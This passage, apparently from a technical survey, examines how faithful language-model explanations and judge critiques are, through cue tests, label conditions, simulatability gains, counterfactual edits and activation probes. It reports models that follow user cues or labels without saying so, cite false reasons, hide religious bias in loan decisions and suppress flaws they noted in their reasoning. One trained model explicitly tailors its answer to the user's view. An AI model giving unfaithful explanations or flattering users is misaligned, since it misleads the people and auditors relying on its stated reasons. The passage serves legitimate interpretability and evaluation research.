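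Mentioning a cue is also different from admitting to following it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, measured the admission in 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The models answered questions on divisive topics, such as a vote on resettling refugees, after seeing evidence of the user's own leanings. The researchers counted reasoning as open only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer. They then calculated

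unstated following = F × (1 − S)

where F is the share of answers that follow the cue and S is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those say so, unstated following is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30% of all answers. This figure shows how often a reader would miss the influence, which S alone does not, since a model that rarely follows the cue can have a low S and do little harm.

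Every model stated its decision less often when the cue appeared in a software tool's output than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 models were also less open when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read a summary of it. None of them was judging answers in these tests, but if judges behave the same way, testing them with a plain label in the prompt will overstate how open they are about cues they find in files or search results.

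The exact rates depend on the grader. A second grading model gave higher rates of stated decisions for all 15 models, although it reproduced the main comparisons.

### Reacting to a label or to what it says

When a label changes a verdict, the judge may have reacted to what the label says or merely to the presence of labels. Tapwal and colleagues used five conditions that help to separate the two:

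| Condition in Tapwal and colleagues | What the judge sees with the two summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels that say a language model wrote summary 1 and an older program wrote summary 2 |
| Flip | The same labels, inverted |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Inverted labels first, then the true ones after the verdict |

In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries in a pair, with nearly the same content, so even the "true" labels were no guide to quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one found no clear winner in 94 of them, the other in 92. The judges were five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave only a verdict and a brief explanation.

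| Judge in Tapwal and colleagues | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 of 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but for three of the five judges it made no difference which summary had which label. The first two conditions alone would suggest that all five strongly favour summaries labelled as a language model's work. If they did, inverting the labels should have pushed them towards summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1 more often than with no labels. The difference between Truth and Flip, which measures the effect of swapping the labels, is 20 points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and zero for the other three. If one of those three had written "I preferred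 the summary by the language model" in its critique, that would have been false.

Tapwal and colleagues also measured explanation drift, which is how much the explanation changes when the verdict stays the same. They turned each explanation into a vector that represents its meaning and calculated

drift = (1 − cos) / 2

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the explanations with and without labels. Drift is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If a label changes the reasons but not the decision, at least one of the two explanations is probably a rationalisation.

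The study reports drift of about 0.75 to 0.81 for all the judges and concludes that the explanations changed substantially. These figures are doubtful because, by the formula, they imply cosines between −0.50 and −0.62, while two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries would normally have a positive cosine. A cosine of 0.8, for example, gives a drift of 0.1. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations whose drift exceeded a threshold, a measure the study also defines.

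Drift can also have a harmless cause, since almost any change to a prompt can change the wording of the reply. A more specific measure is how often the explanation's language matches the label. It did so in about 43% of Mistral's unchanged verdicts and 25–35% of Llama's, but in at most 10% of the other judges'. Placebo badges had about as much effect on Mistral and Llama as real labels.

### Fixing the evidence before the score

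As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues propose Proof-Before-Preference, in which the judge must score from notes it can no longer edit. Under Reveal-After, ordinary judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts when they learned the true labels, compared with 5–22% for judges working from fixed notes.

The ordinary judges may have revised their verdicts for reasons unrelated to the labels. Mistral preferred summary 1 every time under both true and inverted labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its first verdict was wrong. Sending an unrelated message at the same point would test this.

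Fixing the notes also made ties much more common. Without labels, judges with fixed notes called 82–94% of the pairs ties, while ordinary judges never did, although the prompt allowed it. Ties were usually the right verdict for these pairs. But so many ties left few preferences for a label to change, so the result may not hold for pairs in which one summary is clearly better. The judge could also see the labels while it wrote its notes, so a label could influence the notes before they were fixed.

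A judge that ignored every label could still base its verdicts on length and cite unclear prose as the reason. Tapwal and colleagues therefore treat stability under irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

### Omission or unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that doesn't mention a planted hint may only be incomplete. They sampled 128 explanations per question from three small models and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the probability reached almost 90% with 16 explanations for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option, sampling more explanations barely raised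 the probability.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each explanation independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time, but someone who read only one explanation would miss the hint 87% of the time. Sampling many critiques is still an easy way for an auditor to find influences that any one critique leaves out.

Whether an incomplete critique counts as unfaithful depends on the definition. By Barez and colleagues' standard, a critique fails if it omits a label that reversed the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the reasons it does give may also have affected the verdict, and a test that only checks for mention of the label can't show whether they did. This is one reason to test instead whether a critique helps a reader predict the judge's other verdicts.

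### Searching for influences nobody planted

A planted-cue test covers only the influences that the experimenter thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. They tested seven models on decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions:

1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
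2. For each feature, it writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains its decisions.
4. McNemar's test checks whether the feature shifts decisions in one direction. The threshold is 0.05 divided by the number of features, because with 100 features and no correction, about five would appear to matter by chance.
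5. The search discards any feature that the explanations cite in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The last step avoids the problem with Qwen3-235B's acknowledgment rate, because it counts mentions only where the decision moved.

In one loan application, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision, even though the finances were identical. In one version the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern, and in the other it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed that concern. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. An experiment with 100 pairs of applications would have been too small to detect this effect.

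The search also found influences that earlier manual studies of these models did not cover, including formal writing in loan applications and, for one model, Spanish ability in job applications. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain features and either hide or state that preference in its explanations. The search found 85% of the hidden biases and correctly discarded all the stated ones.

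The search can still count a passing mention as an admission. Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations often described an applicant's background as irrelevant to the loan, and the search counted this as citing it. If the background did affect the decision, such an explanation is worse than one that leaves it out, yet the search would drop the background from its list of hidden biases.

The same search could work on a judge, using answers instead of applications and varying features such as length or tone. Changing only one feature at a time would probably be harder with answers. Even with applications, Arcuschin and colleagues had to discard 42% of the candidate features because the rewritten applications also differed in other ways. A more formal version of an answer may also be clearer, so a judge that prefers it and praises its clarity could be giving its actual reason.

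## Using the critique to predict the model's other verdicts

An experimenter can check the reasons a critique gives by testing whether they help a reader predict the judge's verdicts on similar answers. A planted-cue test doesn't check these reasons. If the judge rejected the Minecraft summary for omitting the video game, it should accept the same summary with the game added. A reader who has seen the critique should predict such verdicts better than one who hasn't.

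The reader is usually a second model, called a predictor, which uses the critique to predict the judge's later verdicts rather than grading the critique. The experimenter compares the predictions with those verdicts, even if the verdicts are wrong. A predictor that thinks a summary is good should still predict "flawed" if it expects the judge to reject it.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer also sees the original output, then predicts the output for a changed input. Only counterfactual simulation suits critiques, because a list of faults usually reveals the verdict on the answer it describes.

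### Measuring the gain

The researchers behind *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. Each question describes a person with a handful of facts. The test has five steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a related case from the same dataset that differs in at most two facts, such as a patient in a different age group.
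3. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the related case, and predicts how the model will answer the related case.
4. The predictor makes the prediction again with the explanation added.
5. The model answers the related case, which reveals whether each prediction was right.

The related cases are real records because invented edits can produce impossible patients. They are also close to the original, because a distant case would test the predictor's knowledge of how the model treats matters the explanation never mentioned.

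Simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised simulatability gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The gain is 0.10 and the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, so the explanations removed a third of the predictor's errors. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations misled the predictor. The measure is unstable when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 0.95, one more correct prediction in 100 raises the normalised gain by 0.20.

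### Results for 18 models

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations improved prediction, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Normalised gains ranged from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
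|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
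| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Size mattered mostly among small models. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose with each increase in size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Gemma 3 improved sharply between 1 and 4 billion parameters but not beyond that, and the commercial families showed no clear trend.

The task mattered at least as much. Averaged over the models, the normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about who a vehicle should hit. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had a normalised gain of −30.4%, so predictors did better without them.

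In one dilemma, four men would die if the vehicle continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight.

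The researchers call such explanations "highly misleading" and found that they made up 5–15% of the total (last column of the table). The label is a little strong, because the count includes every case where all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some errors were also unavoidable because the models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%.

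### Explanations borrowed from another model

A predictor can use general knowledge as well as the explanation. For example, it might use the fact that age raises the risk of heart disease to predict that any sensible model will take age into account. The baseline accounts for this general knowledge, but an explanation could still improve predictions by prompting the predictor to use medical facts, without revealing anything about the model under test.

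To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This resembles the swapped critique in tests of revision, except that the replacement explanation is about the same case.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, borrowed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
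| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Borrowed explanations produced 88–95% of the gain. The models' own explanations added only 1.7 to 4.3 points, or roughly 0.5 to 1.2 points of raw accuracy. This advantage is small but consistent across all five model families, and the researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

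Borrowed explanations help partly because predictors expect the model's answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without an explanation and 18.2% with one. Almost any argument for the original answer could correct this bias.

The borrowed explanation may be too strict a comparison, however. Two models trained on similar data may use the same criteria, in which case one model's explanation also describes the other's decision. The difference in gain between a model's own explanation and a borrowed one may therefore underestimate how much an explanation reveals about the model that wrote it, while the full gain may overestimate it.

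Explanations also helped better predictors less. They raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 11.9 points but Gemini 3 Flash's by only 4.8, because Gemini was already right in 79.4% of cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar difference with general-knowledge questions. The researchers changed each question slightly, for example from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?", and asked people and models to predict the model's answer to the new version. Explanations helped both. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, and it depended heavily on how the question was changed. Explanations written after the answer helped slightly more than step-by-step reasoning written before it.

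Some of those gains may have come from the weaker model answering more often, not from better predictions. Without an explanation, it was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of yes-or-no question, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because it could apparently decline to predict.

The results are less encouraging for unusual behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real user conversations for surprising responses and tested which edits to the prompt would prevent them. They then asked the models to explain the responses. The explanations didn't help any of the five predictors, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. This is a harder test than the medical cases, because the search selected behaviour that a reader wouldn't expect. A judge's verdicts probably fall between the two in difficulty, since they are simple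 choices like the medical ones but concern open-ended text. Auditors will often be most interested in odd-looking verdicts, for which the evidence that self-explanations help is weakest.

### Repairing only the flaw the critique names

A critique suggests a particular prediction: if someone repairs the flaw it names and changes nothing else, the judge should be more favourable. The experimenter can test this directly:

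1. Collect the judge's verdict on the original answer several times, or read its probability, and have the judge write a critique.
2. Have an editor repair only the named flaw.
3. Have the same editor make a control edit of similar length that leaves the named flaw in place.
4. Show each version to the original judge in a new prompt that doesn't include the critique or say that anyone edited the answer.
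5. Compare the change in verdict after the repair with the change after the control edit.

This test considers only the judge's own verdict. In the revision test, the scorer measures the answer's quality, and the reviser may also fix flaws the critique never mentioned.

Suppose the critique says that the summary should mention the video game, and the judge gives these probabilities of "flawed":

| Version of the Minecraft summary (invented figures) | Judge that objects to the omission | Judge that objects to short summaries |
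|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "In the video game Minecraft" added | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Equally long true detail about the king added | 0.82 | 0.71 |

For the first judge, the repair lowers the probability by 0.55 and the control edit lowers it by 0.03, so the missing game clearly mattered. For the second judge, both additions have about the same effect, so without the control, the drop from 0.85 to 0.70 would look like modest support for a false critique.

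The control also addresses Herrewijnen and colleagues' worry that a model may respond to traces of another model's style in edited text. If one editor makes both changes, any effect of its style should apply to both versions. The experimenter must still check that the repair fixes only the named flaw. Adding the name of a game is easy, but fixing "the summary is unclear" without changing much else may be impossible. Because a verdict can have several causes, an unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the named flaw had no effect.

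This test is sometimes more informative than measuring how much the critique improves a predictor's accuracy. If the summary omits the game, a capable predictor may already predict, without the critique, that adding it will help, so the critique doesn't improve its accuracy. Adding the game can still show that the critique was right about the judge.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this kind of test on Gemma 3 27B. They asked it to explain some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), and it wrongly described the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Removing all the surrounding code instead left the error rate about as high as it was originally. The parameter names had evidently led the model to expect a range from the minimum to the maximum, although the code computes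 something else.

The same method can expose a false reason. When Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four responses. A judge might similarly prefer an answer because it came first but praise its content.

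The researchers counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. They left out the edits in between. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 13 points, so a smaller gap between the two thresholds would have put many edits in the wrong group.

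### Letting the model make the edit

An experimenter can also ask the model for an edit that would change its decision, known as a counterfactual self-explanation. Kalyvas and colleagues measured the flip rate, the share of such edits that change the model's classification of a text, such as a film review.

The flip rate was strongly correlated with model size (ρ = 0.87). It rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, which implies a difference of more than 70 points between models with 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. This trend can't continue for long because the flip rate can't exceed 100%, so it is a poor guide to the flip rates of today's largest models. Keeping the original classification and the request for an edit in one conversation gave the best flip rate in 12 of 20 settings.

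A flip is limited evidence of the model's actual reasons. The model edits the review toward a given label, so it can succeed by writing convincing praise, whatever made it classify the original as negative. Larger models may flip more of their classifications partly because they write better. When testing a judge, the experimenter can reduce this problem by collecting the critique first and allowing only an edit that addresses it. If the judge's critique is that a fact is missing, but its edit also removes two sentences, a changed verdict doesn't support the critique.

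### Training models to give faithful explanations

Researchers can also use these tests for training, because the correct answers come from the model's own behaviour. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two 8-billion-parameter models for mentioning an inserted word or a user's opinion when, and only when, it had changed their decision. They measured success by the correlation between whether the word or opinion changed the decision and whether the model mentioned it. This correlation is 1 when the two always match and 0 for a model that mentions everything or nothing.

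The correlation between influence and mention started near zero. After training on user opinions, it reached 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3 8B. If a model mentions the opinion half the time, a correlation of 0.664 means that influence and mention agree in about 83% of cases. For inserted words, the correlations were 0.536 and 0.404. The training carried over well to two unseen datasets, where the highest correlation was 0.691.

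The training transferred poorly to other kinds of influence. Llama trained on inserted words reached 0.178 on user opinions, or about 59% agreement by the same calculation. Training on opinions didn't help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. A judge trained to admit that it followed a user's opinion might therefore still not mention that an answer's length influenced it.

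In another experiment, the researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given insertion had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but their explanations still did not mention the insertion.

Two problems make the size of the improvement uncertain. The researchers labeled the insertions as influential or not before training and didn't update the labels afterward, so the models may have scored better partly by changing their decisions to fit the labels. The study also reports identical scores on user opinions for the two kinds of training, which would be an unlikely coincidence and may be an error.

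*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) describes training that rewarded a model for reasoning that helped a predictor anticipate its other answers. This training also worked much better on planted cues than on ordinary changes to questions. With gpt-oss-120b and cues such as a professor's opinion, a score based on how well the predictor detected the cues' influence and avoided false alarms rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, the share of influences it detected rose from 12% to 87%. On related questions without cues, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about two points. The researchers saw no transfer between the two settings, and the training did little for cues that argued against an option.

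One question was whether a woman was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that she wasn't. Before training, the model agreed without mentioning the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's answer. A reader of the second response can easily predict that the model would have said she was wrong if the user hadn't made the suggestion.

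But rewarding predictability can also change the model's decisions. On two of the four sets without cues, Hase and Potts found that prediction improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative. A judge trained this way might learn a crude rule, such as rejecting every answer with a missing fact, which would make its verdicts worse even though its critiques predicted them very well.

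Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of their prompt edits. When asked whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, including on prompts from a different source. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident descriptions of specific edits were often wrong.

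The same study found no sign that the models had privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen3 8B's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. A model can therefore learn to describe its own behaviour accurately from examples, as an outsider would. This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage that a model's own explanations had over borrowed ones, because that experiment tested written explanations without training, while this one tested yes-or-no predictions after training.

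### Predicting without describing the process

An explanation can let a reader predict a model's decisions without describing how the model reached them. For example, Claude says it carries the 1 when adding. A reader could use that explanation to predict its answers to almost any addition problem, even though Claude doesn't add that way. Similarly, if a judge rejects answers for being long but cites factual errors, a reader could predict its verdicts perfectly from its critiques if every long answer in the test contains an error.

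Long answers without errors and short answers with them would expose that judge. A case like Claude's addition has no remedy that uses only inputs and outputs. A defender of the method can reply that an auditor mainly wants to know which answers the judge will reject, and that an explanation that predicts this across a wide range of cases is useful even if the internal process differs from the one it describes. That reply is fair as long as the judge is used on answers like those in the test. Otherwise the process matters, because two processes that give the same verdicts on familiar answers may give different verdicts on new ones.

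A low gain doesn't prove that a critique is unfaithful either. If a judge rejects an answer for an obvious error and says so, the predictor would have predicted the rejection without the critique. Even a faithful critique about a missing video game can't help predict verdicts on versions of the answer that differ only in spelling.

### Critiques as guides to action

Herrewijnen and colleagues object more broadly to tests that change the input and watch the output. They point out that models' answers are unstable, and that a model may ignore the input and rely on what it already knows. For example, models can still assign a sentiment to a review after someone has removed all the words that express it. In their view, this makes it hard to tell what an edit reveals.

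Repeated sampling and control edits deal with much of the instability. As for stored knowledge, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that if an explanation attributes a decision to certain words and removing them changes nothing, this can count as evidence against the explanation. A judge that calls the Minecraft summary flawed because it recognises the story from its training data, rather than because of anything in the summary, should fail the repair test.

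They propose asking instead whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better decisions. For example, a medical model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would check the text as an argument and would have less need to know whether it describes how the model reasoned.

Herrewijnen and colleagues call actionability a "necessary complement" to faithfulness and warn that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This warning is too general for critiques, since a labeler can check a stated fault against the text before acting on it. But it does apply when the action depends on the judge's reasons, for example when a developer rewrites the judge's instructions to remove a bias.

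## Looking for error signals that the critique leaves out

An experimenter can also check the judge's activations, and any reasoning it writes before its final answer, for evidence that it detected a flaw its critique doesn't mention. The discriminator-critique gap can show that a model detects more than its critiques mention on average, while these methods look for omissions in individual responses.

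### Flaws in the reasoning that the answer omits

In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) gave models 4,623 recommendation requests, each with a deliberate fault. In one, a user asks which of two weight benches to buy and mentions only "my weight and the plates", so the model can't tell how strong the bench must be. Other requests contradict the data or depend on facts the data doesn't contain, such as a book's font size. Three grading models decided by majority whether the model had pointed out the fault, grading its reasoning and final answer separately.

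Seven models made their reasoning available, in 31,172 responses. In 6,625 of these, the model noticed the faulty premise in its reasoning but didn't say so in its final answer. The study reports a suppression rate of 0.27:

suppression rate = responses that note the fault only in the reasoning / all responses that note it in the reasoning

The denominator for this rate is the roughly 24,600 responses whose reasoning noted the fault. As a share of all 31,172 responses, the rate is 21%. The original rate ranged from 20% for GPT-5.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but it varied much more by kind of fault than by model.

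| Fault in the request | Responses | Reasoning notes the fault | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary information is missing | 8,908 | 41% | 0.73 |
| Request contradicts itself or the data | 12,604 | 93% | 0.23 |
| Request is unsafe or beyond the system's powers | 2,858 | 88% | 0.19 |
| Data can't confirm what the user asks for | 6,802 | 98% | 0.12 |

Some of these omissions may be reasonable. One of the two benches has a listed weight limit of 600 pounds and the other has none. A model could notice that the user's weight is missing, decide that the first bench is the safer choice anyway, and recommend it without comment. A judge could also notice a small flaw and set it aside before giving its verdict. If a flaw appears only in the reasoning, we know that the judge detected it, but not that it affected the verdict.

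*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) makes a similar comparison using misleading hints. It covers 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models chose the wrong option that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. With Chen and colleagues' denominator, the suppression rate is 5,820 / 9,222, or 0.63.

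That rate depends on a search for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. A very short answer may also omit the hint because it omits all explanation. But in 11.8% of cases, neither text contained a keyword. This suggests that the written reasoning is an incomplete record too, which is a good reason to look at activations.

### How a linear probe works

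To train a probe that recognises wrong answers, an experimenter has a model answer questions with known correct answers and records its activations at one layer, usually at the last token of each answer. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, this gives 2,048 numbers per answer. Logistic regression then finds a weight for each number:

p(wrong) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The probe is linear because it uses only a weighted sum. The weights also define a direction along which shifting the activations raises the probe's score.

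With 2,048 weights and only 100 training answers, a probe could fit the training data perfectly by chance. The training procedure therefore penalises large weights, and the experimenter tests the probe on new questions. The experimenter must also choose the layer without using the test questions.

The usual metric is AUROC, which here measures how often a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

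*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) tested probes on three-digit additions by Gemma 2 2B. One probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum. Both reached over 90% accuracy in the later layers. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so the second probe must have found the correct digit for roughly 80% or more of the wrong answers.

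The probe might have done the addition itself, using the two numbers in the question. To check this, the researchers trained probes on an early layer. These probes could recover the two numbers almost perfectly, but probes for the sum worked well only in later layers. The model had apparently computed at least part of the correct result and then written a different answer. In longer problems, the researchers asked the model to redo the steps that the probes flagged. The model corrected up to 11% of its wrong steps and didn't make any of its right steps wrong.

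### High confidence in wrong solutions

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared a probe with what the model said about its own work. They trained the probe on solutions to 100 mathematics problems and tested it on solutions to 200 others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.95, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

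The probe did less well on other models, with an AUROC on new problems of 0.72 for a smaller Qwen model, 0.74 for a larger one and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yuan and colleagues also report 0.98 for Qwen2.5-72B, but from cross-validation on the 100 training problems. That model solved only 33% of the problems, compared with 53% for the 3B model. Many of its wrong answers may have been unfinished or badly formatted, which a probe could easily detect.

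A probe can also do well by recognising hard problems, without detecting errors in particular solutions. The researchers therefore sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average probe score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.69 across the four models compared. The probes evidently detected something about individual solutions, but much of the 0.95 probably reflects the difficulty of the problems.

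Yuan and colleagues argue that the models conceal the signal, because a classifier that read only the words of the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.59, against 0.79 for a probe at that step. But their classifier used little more than word frequencies. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) gave a text classifier 11 features of complete solutions, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked. This classifier reached 0.77 to 0.78 on two Qwen3 models, against 0.81 for the probe, so most of what the probe detected could also be detected from the text.

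Subhnil and colleagues also tested whether probes could find the step after which a solution could no longer be saved. No single probe did this better than simply guessing a step late in the solution. A probe may therefore indicate that an answer is wrong without showing whether the critique identifies the right flaw.

### Attempts to turn the signal into corrections

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using the signal to improve answers:

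- They removed the probe's direction from the activations while the model was writing. The 3B model's accuracy rose from 53% to at most 56%, and fell to 47% at the strongest setting. A 7B model's rose from 60% to at most 64%.
- They sampled 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. The 3B model then solved 62% of the problems, against 75% with a majority vote.
- They had the models revise their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by three points, and revising only the wrong ones raised it by one.
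- They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. In the 3B model, full replacement cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new activations cut it to 0%.

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The experiments support only the narrower conclusion that these methods did not reliably correct answers. Choosing among solutions and asking for revisions don't alter the activations that carry the signal, so those tests can't show whether the signal has an effect. The copied activations apparently disrupted the model's other computations, and such damage doesn't show what the signal normally does.

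The removal experiment is closer to a causal test, but it measured the wrong outcome for this purpose. If a direction records that a solution is wrong, removing it should make the model less likely to notice the mistake, but there is no reason to expect the mistake to disappear. A better test would check whether removal changes the model's verdict or stated confidence.

In one contrary result, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47% when the researchers subtracted the error direction in the copying experiment. The percentages fit a test of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two problems.

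### Detecting an error without predicting its effect

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems in which they had replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. Probes distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions. The probes also detected kinds of error absent from their training data, with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

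The same probes couldn't predict whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The two results are compatible because a probe that scores every corrupted problem near 0.99 can separate corrupted from clean problems perfectly without predicting which corrupted problems the model will get wrong.

The second result is also imprecise. Injecting an error lowered accuracy by only four to eight percentage points in most models, and the reported percentages are consistent with about 86 problems per condition. That would be a net drop of three to seven problems, so the estimates may be based on very few failures.

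The near-perfect detection may not mean the model was aware of an error either. When the researchers averaged over all the words in the prompt, a probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, before the network had computed anything, so the corrupted problems must differ from the clean ones in their wording or numbers. A probe that read only the last token started at chance and improved sharply after one layer, which is better evidence that the network had processed the error.

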